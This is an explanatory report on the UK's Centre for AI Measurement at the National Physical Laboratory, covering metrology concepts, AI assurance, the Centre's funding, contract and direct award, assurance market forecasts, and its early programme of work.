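# The UK's Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory

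## What is the Centre for AI Measurement, and what does a national measurement laboratory do?

On 29 January 2026 the UK government announced the Centre for AI Measurement, a programme at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to develop better methods of testing AI systems and help companies apply those methods. NPL said that day that the centre aimed to underpin "AI assurance" (roughly, checking whether an AI system deserves trust) with metrology, the science of measurement. The government is paying £10.5 million for four years of work, and the centre officially launched on 10 November 2026.

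*Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL's invitation to the event, describes the work more concretely. The Centre's staff are to develop methods for defining what a test measures, quantifying the uncertainty in its result, and gathering reliable evidence of how AI systems perform in practice. Defining quantities and stating uncertainties are routine in a laboratory that measures mass and time, and the Centre is based on the expectation that the same practices will work for software.

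### The National Physical Laboratory

According to NPL's position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, each country has one national metrology institute, which maintains the country's measurement standards. NPL is the UK's institute. Its counterparts include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) in Germany.

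NPL dates from 1900 and began at Bushy House in Teddington, in south-west London. Its founders saw it as an extension of the nearby Kew Observatory and wanted it to verify instruments, test materials and determine physical constants. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, controlled it for the first 18 years, as the Science Museum Group's *National Physical Laboratory* recounts. Over 1,000 people work there today, according to NPL's *About us*.

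The state owns NPL, but it has become slightly unclear which department is responsible for it. NPL's *Corporate information* describes it as a public corporation owned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Prime Minister broke up that department in July 2026 and shared out its functions, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now funds the National Measurement System, the network of laboratories to which NPL belongs, according to NPL's *National Metrology Institute*.

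Most people rely on NPL only indirectly, such as when a pharmacist gives them a tablet of a stated dose or a shop charges them by weight.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

If a greengrocer's scale reads 1.000 kg for a bag of apples, a metrologist would want to know much more before accepting that number.

The measurand is the quantity that someone sets out to measure, and its definition has to be precise enough for other people to measure the same thing. For the greengrocer, "the apples" is too loose a definition because it doesn't specify whether the bag counts, or whether the apples are dry or still wet from washing. Two shopkeepers with perfect scales can still disagree by 10 g because one of them included the bag.

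To calibrate a scale, an engineer places a weight of known mass on it and records the difference between that mass and the reading. Correcting the scale afterwards is a separate step called adjustment. The weight's mass is known because a calibration laboratory has compared it with a better weight, which was itself compared with a better one, and so on up to the national standard at NPL. Above the national standard is the definition of the kilogram, which since 2019 has been based on a fixed value for the Planck constant, a constant of nature. Before that, it was based on a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. Traceability means having such a chain, unbroken and documented, with the uncertainty known at each step.

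Measurement uncertainty is a stated range of values that the measurand could reasonably have, given the result. Here is how a metrologist might arrive at one for the apples, with invented figures of a realistic size:

- The greengrocer weighs the same bag many times, and the readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2 g.
- The display moves in steps of 5 g, so rounding hides up to 2.5 g in either direction. By the usual rule for an error that could lie anywhere in such an interval, this counts as 2.5/√3, or 1.44 g.
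- The engineer's test weight carries an uncertainty of 0.05 g from its own calibration.

Independent errors partly cancel, so the metrologist adds the squares of the uncertainties and takes the square root: √(2² + 1.44² + 0.05²) ≈ 2.5 g. Doubling that gives a range that should contain the true mass about 95% of the time, and the full result is 1.000 kg ± 0.005 kg.

Leaving out the test weight does not change the answer, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the weighing at the counter. Physicists know the kilogram far more precisely than any greengrocer needs. The exercise is useful because it shows that a steadier scale with finer steps would help, while a more expensive test weight would waste money.

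Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, such as when a greengrocer weighs the same bag on the same scale ten times in five minutes. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when the laboratory, operator or equipment changes. A scale that always reads 50 g too high has excellent repeatability but gives the wrong weight. Weighing the bag at the shop next door would reveal the error, unless an engineer had set up both scales with the same inaccurate weight. Because results can agree and still be wrong, metrologists also want the chain of calibrations back to the kilogram.

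Most of this vocabulary transfers easily to AI. One can ask what exactly a chatbot test measures, or how much the score changes when a different team runs it. Traceability is harder because no laboratory maintains a reference quantity of accuracy, fairness or safety against which others can compare theirs. NPL partly concedes this in its position paper, where it says that the physical infrastructure for measurement has existed for over a century, but the assets for a digital equivalent have not. For now, NPL makes more modest proposals, including standard data sets of assessed quality and a record of where an AI system's data came from and what happened to it. Such a record is useful, but it is debatable whether these proposals amount to traceability, because the labels in a data set can be wrong even when its origins are fully recorded.

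### What AI assurance covers

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system functions, evaluating means judging its risks and effects, and communicating means sharing the results, whether in an internal report or through a certificate. The firm that develops the system, the firm that uses it or an outside specialist can do this work.

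In its January announcement, NPL described assurance somewhat differently, as identifying and mitigating risks before they affect businesses or the public. Mitigation goes beyond measurement, since a person can measure a risk accurately and do nothing about it. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* notes that the meaning of assurance terms varies between UK organisations and between countries. This report uses the government's definition.

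A hypothetical hospital purchase shows how the parts fit together. The hospital is considering buying an AI tool to flag suspected lung tumours on chest X-rays. AI already assists with a third of the chest X-rays in England's health service, about 2.4 million scans, according to the UK government's progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

**Testing** produces a result under stated conditions. The supplier runs the tool on 1,000 old X-rays for which doctors have since confirmed the diagnosis. Of the 100 patients with a tumour, the tool flags 90. Of the 900 without one, it wrongly flags 45, or 5%. So two out of three flags are correct on this collection of images.

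**Evaluation** means working out what the result implies for the decision at hand. Suppose only one X-ray in 100 at this hospital shows a tumour, compared with one in ten in the test. Out of 10,000 X-rays, the tool would catch 90 of the 100 tumours, the same proportion as in the test, but would also raise 495 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy patients. Fewer than one flag in six would be correct, and the radiologists' workload would be very different even though the tool's error rates were the same. This calculation also assumes that those error rates apply to this hospital's machines and patients, which the test cannot establish. Crick (2026) makes the general point in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user needs to understand the conditions of a test, its uncertainty, and how far the results apply in the user's own setting, including how much human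 oversight there will be.

**Certification** is a third party's statement that a product, system or organisation meets a written standard. The hospital should check what any certificate covers. For example, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, covers how a company manages its AI work. A supplier could legitimately hold one even if its X-ray tool missed half of all tumours.

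**Accreditation** is formal confirmation that a certifier or test laboratory is competent to do its job. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) provides it. UKAS would assess whoever certified the X-ray tool, not the tool itself.

For AI, the upper levels are still underdeveloped. When the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025, UKAS was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them, and officials found their quality hard to judge. A hospital buying an AI system today may well have little more than a test result to rely on, so the quality of that test matters a great deal.

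### Three meanings of "standard"

ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* says the Centre's purpose is to create "scientifically rigorous standards for AI models". The government's progress report, published on the day of the announcement, says the Centre will help create "global standards for testing, verification and validation". Similarly, Bhandari (2025), writing as NPL's chief digital innovation officer in *Measuring Trust in AI*, said the laboratory's AI programme was laying the groundwork for "a global AI assurance standard".

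The word "standard" can mean three different things, and the greengrocer's scale involves all of them. The first is a physical reference, such as the national standard of mass. NPL maintains these references, and the Science Museum Group lists time, length, mass, density and force among them. The second is a written specification that a standards body has agreed and published. For shop scales, EN 45501 sets out how accurate a weighing instrument must be and how to test it. The UK's national body for such documents is the British Standards Institution (BSI), not NPL. The third is a legal requirement. Under the Weights and Measures Act 1985, a trader who uses a false scale commits an offence, regardless of what any written specification says.

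The UK government illustrates the different kinds of written standards with the example of auditing an AI system for bias. Some standards define "bias", some give methods for measuring it, some cover how an organisation should manage the process, and some deal with how much bias is acceptable before the system goes into use. A measurement laboratory has expertise in the methods but no special authority on how much bias is acceptable, because that depends on who gets hurt and what the alternatives are.

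The Centre contributes to written standards, but only indirectly. Its scientists can devise a test method, try it out and offer it to the committees that write standards, but they cannot make law. They also cannot produce a physical standard for trustworthiness, as one can for mass. The closest equivalent would be a carefully checked reference data set that many laboratories could use to compare their tests.

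### Methods and support, without regulatory powers

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract award notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists four tasks for the Centre: speeding up the creation of new testing and evaluation tools, researching good practice and performance measures, supporting companies that develop assurance products, and coordinating knowledge sharing. The Centre is not a regulator, and none of these tasks would let NPL inspect a company, demand access to a model or keep a product off the market.

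Each sector's regulators hold those powers, where they exist. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates AI as a medical device, would still be responsible for regulating the X-ray tool. The Centre is also separate from the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the security risks of advanced AI.

NPL mainly offers expertise and a degree of independence. It does not compete with the companies that build AI models, so it can work with rival firms without favouring its own product. It does have some conflict of interest, because the position paper includes plans for an on-demand service to provide confidence in specific aspects of AI systems, but the conflict is much smaller than when a developer assesses its own systems.

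The same paper describes limits on what metrology institutes can do. Ongoing conformity assessment, which means checking that AI products continue to meet stated requirements, is probably outside their remit, as is the wider governance of AI. Most institutes lack the in-house expertise to judge how a system affects the people and organisations around it, so NPL advises them to find partners for that work. They also have far less money and far fewer staff than the large technology companies. Metrologists' thoroughness makes their work valuable but slow, and an AI system may have changed before the report on it is ready.

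## Why did the government pay for it, and on what terms?

The Centre grew out of a plan to get British organisations to use more AI. Within days of the July 2024 election, the new government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write what became the AI Opportunities Action Plan. It was published in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. In the 29th, Clifford asked the government to invest significantly in new assurance tools, partly by expanding a grant programme at the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and to back tools for checking whether AI systems perform as claimed. The stated purpose was to "increase trust and adoption".

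The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) accepted the recommendation but promised little. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), DSIT said officials would seek to prioritise more money for the institute's grants, continue their existing work on assurance, and explore other ways of growing the "domestic AI safety market", with delivery set for spring 2026. Neither Clifford's recommendation nor the response mentioned NPL or a measurement centre, although DSIT already knew the laboratory well. By the time DSIT published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the assurance market, officials had started working with NPL and its American counterpart, NIST, on a glossary of AI governance terms.

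### Four problems in the assurance market

In that study, officials promised a plan for the market by the end of 2024. The government published it on 3 September 2025 as the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. A third party here is a firm that neither builds nor uses the AI system it checks. The roadmap describes four problems that hold such firms back: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

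Buyers can't easily tell good AI assurance from bad, and written standards are still developing. Officials cited a World Privacy Forum report as finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. That probably overstates the problem, because in the 2024 market study DSIT described the same finding as covering tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" such metrics, and a tool can mention a metric without using it.

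Skills are scarce because AI assurance requires an unusual mix of knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards. Assurance firms told officials that they struggled to hire people who had all four. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, found that these firms rely on in-house training for auditors because outside courses are expensive and teach little of practical use.

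Access is another problem. An outsider checking the X-ray tool from the hospital example might need its training images, its parameters or a log of every update. The supplier may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, or may not know how much it can safely share. The AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one technical fix, secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for evaluating a model without exposing confidential material.

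AI changes so quickly that assurers keep needing new tests, but investors have little incentive to pay for them. Outside firms also see little of how developers build their systems, which makes it hard to design tests for emerging risks.

Officials considered certification for assurance methods, or accreditation for the firms that use them, but decided it was too early for either to achieve much. Best practice is still emerging, and a certificate could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. This is the document's best argument for a measurement laboratory, since someone has to develop and test a method before anyone can sensibly certify it. But officials did not draw that conclusion there. They chose a consortium to build an assurance profession, a skills framework, a map of the information that assurers need, and an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

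Four months later, DSIT gave notice that it would hire NPL. In its progress report of 29 January 2026, the UK government counted 38 of the Action Plan's 50 actions as met and listed the roadmap, the fund and the new Centre together as steps towards a domestic market for assurance, but it did not explain why it had added the Centre. The AI Security Institute, which received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, was not an obvious home for the work because it concentrates on security. That does not explain why DSIT didn't put another £10.5 million into the fund instead. Ministers have explained at length why AI assurance needs help but have said very little about why that help should be a centre at NPL. Most plausibly, the Centre is meant to supply the government-backed tools that Clifford asked for and to deal with the quality problem raised in the roadmap.

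### How big is the market?

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, made the economic case in the roadmap's foreword. She wrote that the UK's assurance market had over 524 companies, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024, and could reach over £18.8 billion by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". Gross value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms.

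The first two numbers come from the 2024 market study that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The 524 firms are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that offer assurance alongside other services, 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house, and 84 specialists. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. So most of this market is made up of companies whose main business is something else, and the largest group builds AI. That is a problem if the aim is public trust, because people in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

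The roadmap's introduction gives a different count, 161 UK-based assurance firms, and attributes it to the same study. The study's main report does not include that figure. The figure may refer to a narrower group of companies, but officials did not say which.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers persist. Peter Kyle, who was Science Secretary when the study came out, wrote in its foreword that the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken". On Frontier's forecast, government action would account only for growth beyond that figure.

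The £18.8 billion figure appears in neither the study's main report nor Frontier's summary, and the roadmap cites no source for it. It may come from a more optimistic scenario in Frontier's detailed analysis. The roadmap gives no method either, but readers can calculate the growth rate that the figure implies. If the market starts at £1.01 billion in 2024 and grows for 11 years, the annual rate is (final value ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1.

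| | Frontier's forecast | The roadmap's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Value added in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Stated condition | Recent growth continues, many barriers persist | Barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed |
| Implied growth per year | 18.5% | 30.4% |
| Implied value in 2030 | £2.8 billion | £5.0 billion |

To account for the gap between the two forecasts, removing barriers would therefore have to add 12 percentage points to growth every year for 11 years. Neither source shows why the effect should be that large.

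Even the lower figure is extrapolated from a short run of growth in a very young market. The study counted 84 specialist firms, up from 17 in an earlier government study, but some of that increase may come from a more thorough search. Estimates of demand are also imprecise. Frontier estimated that customers might be willing to spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than assurance firms were selling.

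But AI is growing much faster than 18.5% a year. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the value added of the whole UK AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024, up from £5.8 billion the year before. DSIT's market study treats assurance as a "derivative product", meaning that people buy more of it when they use more AI. In 2024 the assurance market was equivalent to about 8.6% of the AI sector, though the two overlap only partly because many assurance suppliers aren't AI companies. If that ratio stayed the same, assurance would reach £18.8 billion when the AI sector reached about £220 billion, or roughly 8% of the current British economy. This isn't absurd given how fast AI is advancing, but it would depend mostly on the growth of AI, and measuring AI would have little effect on it.

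### Is a larger market the right goal?

A bigger assurance market is an odd goal in itself, because assurance is a cost to whoever buys it. Nobody judges the system of weights and measures by how much scale inspectors earn. If NPL's scientists developed a test that did in a day what now takes a consultant a month, the market might shrink, but everyone except the consultants would be better off.

Frontier's account of why the market falls short gives a better reason for spending public money. It names four barriers, which are standard ideas in economics:

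- **Information asymmetry:** the seller of an assurance service knows how good it is and the buyer doesn't. Careful firms then struggle to charge more than careless ones.
- **Positive externalities:** some of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay. A company that spends a million pounds developing a sound test for bias can't easily stop its competitors from copying the method, so it may never start.
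- **Uncertainty about the AI market:** firms hesitate to invest when they don't know which systems or rules they will face. DSIT's study found that companies were unsure how UK regulation would develop and how it would fit with foreign laws such as the EU AI Act.
- **Coordination failure:** a common test method is worth most when everyone uses it, so each firm waits for the others.

A public laboratory could help with all of these except perhaps the uncertainty, much of which is up to legislators. Frontier also recommended support for research and development as one of its five policy areas. This argument doesn't depend on the forecasts. The Centre's entire budget is about 1% of what the assurance market contributed to the economy in 2024 alone, so it could easily be worth the money even if the market never came near £18.8 billion.

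Clifford's purpose was to get more people to use AI, and it is less certain that better assurance would do that. *Assuring growth* (2024), a report from the Social Market Foundation think tank, uses self-driving cars as an example. It cites Forbes research in which 93% of Americans had concerns about the cars, with safety the top concern. Forbes considered these concerns a major reason for slow growth projections. This makes the link plausible, but poll answers about a product are weak evidence of what would get people to use it.

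DSIT's own study gives some reason for doubt. Most users of assurance were trying to protect their reputations, and members of the public judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. A company that cares mainly about its reputation needs a certificate that impresses people, and one based on inaccurate tests may do that just as well. More accurate tests would increase justified trust only if the marks people recognise came to depend on those tests.

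### What the contract requires

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology set out the terms in a notice on 12 February 2026. It had signed the contract with NPL Management Limited, the company that runs the laboratory, on 21 January, eight days before the public announcement. The price is £10.5 million before VAT and £12.6 million with it. NPL has to pass the VAT on to the tax authority, so the lower figure better indicates what it can spend.

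The contract runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030 and is worth about £2.6 million a year. If one scientist costs £150,000 a year including overheads (an illustrative figure), that would pay for 17 scientists and leave nothing for computing. The Centre officially launched in November 2026, seven months into the contract.

For this money, DSIT expects a programme that ranges from research on testing to support for assurance companies. The performance targets in the notice are undemanding. NPL must produce at least three research outputs a year, and a team of 17 scientists could probably write three papers in that time without much effort. NPL must also deliver at least three collaborative research projects or industry events in total, and meet a further target for events and external engagements. It reports every 12 months.

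A more serious weakness is that these targets count activities, so NPL could meet every one of them without any company using its methods. A notice gives only a summary, and the contract itself may require more. It is also hard to set useful numerical targets for early research, because nobody knows in advance which methods will work. Still, a target such as "five assurance firms have adopted a method from the Centre by 2029" would have been closer to what the government says it wants.

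### Why was there no competition?

UK public bodies normally have to let suppliers compete for a contract of this size, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology chose NPL directly. The department published a transparency notice, which is advance notice of a direct award, at 10:39 am on 7 January 2026. It published the award notice 31 minutes later.

This was less abrupt than it looks, because the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology could not sign until after a standstill, a pause in which other suppliers can object, ended on 16 January. It signed on 21 January, two days after the earliest date it had given, so a challenge probably didn't delay it. But the standstill lasted only eight working days, including the day of the notice, which gave a university little time to discover the contract, find partners and decide whether to challenge a major funder.

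The legal ground was "single supplier – technical reasons". According to the transparency notice's summary, this requires that competition is absent for technical reasons and that there are no reasonable alternatives. For example, a hospital would meet the first condition if it needed a scanner part that only one factory had the equipment to make. But if a different part worked just as well, the hospital would have a reasonable alternative and couldn't rely on this ground. Believing that one supplier is the best of several isn't enough either, since the purpose of a competition is to find the best supplier.

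One argument for choosing NPL without a competition is that it is the UK's only national metrology institute. If the government wanted to apply the methods behind the kilogram to AI, no other British organisation had the same experience of maintaining national standards or the same role in working with foreign metrology institutes. Building up a second institution would have duplicated much of this at public expense. NPL was also independent of AI developers, and a competition would have taken months in a field where methods go out of date quickly.

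The case against is that much of the contract isn't metrology in this narrow sense. Universities research how to evaluate AI, and many organisations can support start-ups or run events. BSI, the UK's standards body, already sells a service that tests algorithms and data sets. The government also counts 524 companies supplying AI assurance in the UK, which makes it hard to maintain that, for technical reasons, nobody could compete for the work of helping them. NPL has acknowledged that most metrology institutes lack the expertise to judge how AI affects people and organisations, and a competing bid might have been stronger in that area.

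Without rival bids, it is also hard to know whether £10.5 million was a good price or whether another bidder would have accepted tougher targets.

The technical ground looks strong for research on uncertainty and comparability and for work with other countries' metrology institutes, but weaker for industry support and knowledge sharing. DSIT could have bought the measurement research from NPL and invited bids for the rest, though at £2.6 million a year, the cost of managing two contracts might have outweighed the benefit. The department may have considered this, but in its one-sentence published justification it repeats the legal conditions without explaining how NPL meets them.

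### The separate £11 million fund

The contract appears to be separate from the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, although the two are close in size. The government listed both in its January 2026 progress report, eight days after signing NPL's contract, and still promised that the fund's first round would open that spring. The contract also pays one chosen supplier, while the fund is open to applications. If they are separate, the government has committed £21.5 million in total before VAT. It has not said whether both amounts come from the same budget.

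The fund is for new ways to assure highly capable AI systems, which are also a focus of NPL's contract. The money is for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, according to *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The fund would be much larger than DSIT's previous scheme of this kind, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias.

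It is unclear whether the fund has paid out anything. In September 2025, DSIT's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* said applications were due to open "in the Spring", and the progress report repeated this. No official source appears to confirm that the round opened. The database entry, which an OECD analyst last updated on 28 July 2026, still says the fund "will issue" the £11 million and does not mention an open round.

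The entry is weak evidence. The analyst may have reused the roadmap's wording, and the entry gives the fund's start year as 2023, two years before the government announced the fund. The Prime Minister's decision to break up DSIT could have disrupted the fund, but it came in July, after the spring deadline. Any delay would also affect the Centre, because the fund was supposed to help companies build new assurance tools, and those companies would be natural early users of NPL's methods.

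## What has the Centre set out to do, and what has it done so far?

By early December 2026, eight months into the contract, NPL had named a head for the Centre, asked people in the field what the Centre should work on, and held a launch event. It had published little about methods, so the best guide to how the Centre might test AI is work that NPL did before the contract began.

### Four tasks become three programme areas

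The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology set NPL four tasks in the contract. In its invitation to the November launch, NPL grouped the work into three programme areas, which match the tasks roughly as follows:

| Task in the contract | Programme area at the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a centre of excellence to speed up the creation of new testing and evaluation tools | No area of its own; the work fits under the first two areas | Less emphasis on new tools |
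| Research good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable AI systems | Advance the measurement science behind AI testing and evaluation | No mention of highly capable systems |
| Help industry develop, validate and verify new assurance products and services | Help industry develop, test and apply assurance approaches in real-world contexts | More emphasis on practical use |
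| Coordinate knowledge sharing among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners | Improve coordination, knowledge sharing and capability across the wider sector | Capability added, international partners not named |

Merging the first two tasks makes sense because the first is mostly setting up the Centre. The missing reference to highly capable AI systems could matter more. In January, NPL gave the spread of such systems through the economy as a reason for having the Centre, but the November invitation refers only to AI in general. A summary on an event page doesn't change a contract, and NPL may have wanted to attract a broad audience. Still, the two kinds of work are very different. Testing a chest X-ray tool requires X-rays and radiologists, while testing the most advanced general-purpose models requires access to those models and a lot of computing power. A team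 of perhaps 17 people would struggle to do both well.

NPL also changed what it promised. In January it said it would get assurance tools to market faster and give the UK a competitive advantage. By November it was promising "more robust, repeatable and comparable approaches" to assessing AI, which is closer to what a measurement laboratory can deliver. The industry seems to want this too. The technology trade association techUK says in *One year on* that buyers can't easily compare assurance providers' claims without common benchmarks and metrics, and that the Centre exists to close this gap.

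It is unclear how much money is available to companies, because the £10.5 million contract may come out of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. In January NPL called the Centre "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund", and Crick also describes it as part of that fund. If the contract money does come out of the fund, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else, and the government has committed £11 million in total rather than £21.5 million. However, officials were still promising a round of applications after they had signed the contract, and NPL's launch invitation mentions "future funding and support opportunities".

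### The life cycle that NPL brought with it

In its January announcement, NPL gave one example of its existing work on confidence in AI, a procedure for building AI systems. NPL scientists published the procedure in April 2024 in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues). It divides the work into three layers. Developers can move between the layers in either direction, because a change in one may affect the others.

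For the first layer, risk analysis, NPL's scientists use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. An organisation sets up its rules and responsibilities ("govern"), works out where the system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), analyses and tracks those risks ("measure"), and decides which to deal with first ("manage"). This produces a risk register, a controlled list of what might go wrong and what the team has done about it. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, one entry might be that it misses tumours in images from older machines.

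The second layer is software engineering, where the output is a working AI system. Testing is harder here than for ordinary software. If a program for sorting numbers puts them in the wrong order, it has a bug. If an AI system misreads one X-ray, it may still be a good system, because its accuracy is the proportion of cases it gets right. Levene and colleagues describe several ways to look for faults despite this:

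- In differential testing, engineers run several versions of the same algorithm on the same data and look for disagreements.
- In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that should not affect the answer. Rotating an X-ray slightly should not make a tumour disappear.
- In fuzz testing, they feed the system invalid, unexpected or random data. For the X-ray tool, this could be a photograph of a shoe.

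Engineers also need to know whether they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they can measure how much of the code the tests ran. This is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, and Levene and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for a proposed substitute, counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. They suggest looking at the test data instead. A test is weak if its data are too similar to the training data, or if they don't resemble what the system will meet in use. Ways to measure this are still being developed, and working on them would be natural for the Centre.

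The third layer is measurement. NPL's scientists sort the qualities they want from an AI system into technical ones such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as privacy and algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability. Developers pick the technical and socio-technical qualities that matter for their application, choose a metric for each, and assess the system against it.

NPL says it can innovate most in this third layer, but the layer is also the least finished. Levene and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure whether an AI system's decisions are explainable. They propose scoring privacy on matters such as legal compliance and documentation, which is closer to an audit than a measurement. For fairness, one of their tests is whether a lender's system treats two applicants differently when they differ only in sex. The idea is clear, but a tester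 would also need to know how many pairs to try and how large a difference counts as unfair.

It is more surprising that the paper leaves out uncertainty, the subject a metrology institute knows best. Levene and colleagues insist that any measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete, but they leave it to another paper and assume that developers have already built uncertainty into the AI system.

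They conclude that the next step is to try the life cycle on real cases. NPL cited the paper almost two years later but did not mention any such trial.

### "Getting the Measure of AI"

NPL can also draw on a set of principles from a two-day meeting in October 2025. The meeting was part of a series that revives symposia the laboratory held between 1953 and 1963, according to NPL's *Bushy House Scientific meetings*. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the presentations and discussions, so it offers expert opinion rather than new experiments.

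Stacie Hoffmann, who now leads the Centre, set out the report's five principles in a March 2026 article, also called *Getting the Measure of AI*. She writes that organisations want to adopt AI but don't know how to evaluate it, which metrics to choose or who should be accountable for it.

The first principle is to make AI concepts and standards understandable to people in different professions. Even an accurate test can mislead a buyer who doesn't understand the result, as in the earlier hospital example.

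The second is to judge an AI system by its purpose and by what happens if it fails. A spam filter that gets one email in 100 wrong is a nuisance, but the same error rate could be unacceptable in a system that controls a train.

The third is to measure whole systems and their real-world effects, not just models. A tool that spots more tumours won't help patients if radiologists ignore its warnings.

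The fourth covers transparency, explainability and accountability. People harmed by a system need to be able to find out what happened and who is responsible.

The fifth is to keep evaluating systems after an organisation has adopted them, because both the software and the people it serves may change. Such evaluation is apparently uncommon. In March 2026 NPL and Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held a workshop on assurance at a summit in Glasgow. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that assurance firms there said they mostly evaluate systems before deployment. Monitoring after deployment is the service customers request least.

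These principles are sensible, but the second and third are hard to reconcile with the Centre's aim of comparable results. If two hospitals measure the real-world effects of the same X-ray tool, they may get different answers because their patients and staff differ, and both answers may be correct. Someone choosing between two tools needs them tested under identical conditions. A hospital could reasonably want a standard test to compare products, followed by a local trial of the better one. NPL can design the standard test in Teddington, but the hospital would have to run much of the trial itself.

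Responses at the Glasgow workshop also suggest that better methods may not be what the market most needs. Pratt reports that 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. When asked how policymakers could increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, which the Centre has no power to pass. Attendees at an assurance workshop are not a neutral sample, but they have little reason to understate demand for their services.

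### The call for evidence

In early September 2026, five months into the contract, NPL asked outsiders what the Centre should work on. Crick said the answers would help NPL decide which testing problems to address first and how to support work on better evaluation methods. The call closed on 9 October.

NPL wanted to hear from assurance firms, AI developers, organisations that buy or use AI, researchers, regulators and standards bodies. It asked all of them which capabilities were missing, what made them hard to provide, and where public support would add value. Questions about respondents' own needs were optional. NPL focused the call mainly on technical topics (methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure), but acknowledged that governance and regulation also matter.

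An open call is an easy way to find problems that scientists in Teddington haven't thought of, but it is less useful for ranking them. Assurance firms have time to respond and an interest in recommending subsidies for assurance, while a hospital that bought a bad AI tool may never hear about the call. Crick also noticed that the questionnaire's list of sectors had no category for the creative industries, media, sport or culture, so anyone from those fields had to select "Other".

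NPL does not appear to have published the responses or a summary of them. It was due to introduce the Centre's first programme of work at the launch, only a month after the closing date, so it either analysed the responses quickly or had settled much of the programme beforehand.

### The launch on 10 November

NPL held the launch at its Teddington site, and the event was fully booked. Peter Thompson, NPL's chief executive, opened the programme, followed by a video message from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and a speech by a government official. A 20-minute session on the Centre's mission, scope and strategy came next.

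Two NPL scientists were then to share 20 minutes for the most technical part of the afternoon. James Adams, who also works on NPL's facial recognition tests, was to speak on "From frameworks to protocols: Bridging the AI measurement gap". Paul Duncan, a co-author of the life cycle, was to follow with "AI measurement protocols in action".

As far as is publicly known, NPL has not released a transcript, but the life cycle paper gives a good idea of what the gap is. Levene and colleagues point out that NIST's framework doesn't prescribe which tests to run, so its users must choose their own. Two companies can therefore both follow it and produce results that nobody can compare. A measurement protocol is a written procedure that removes this choice. For the X-ray tool, a framework might call for the hospital to monitor accuracy, while a protocol would specify how many X-rays to use, how to select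 them, who confirms the diagnoses, what counts as a flag, and how to report the result and its uncertainty.

If NPL makes such protocols its main product, that would be a change from the life cycle, which is a framework. It would suit a small centre, because a useful protocol can cover a single narrow task. But AI has many such tasks, and someone has to choose which ones to write protocols for.

The first panel, on measurement science, included Oliver Jones of the AI Security Institute, Adam Leon Smith, who is deputy chair of the UK's national AI standards committee, and Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute. Burr's team is building a "proving ground" where developers, operators and regulators can test AI against measurable outcomes, starting with air traffic control. This applies the third principle, because the proving ground tests systems in something like their working environment.

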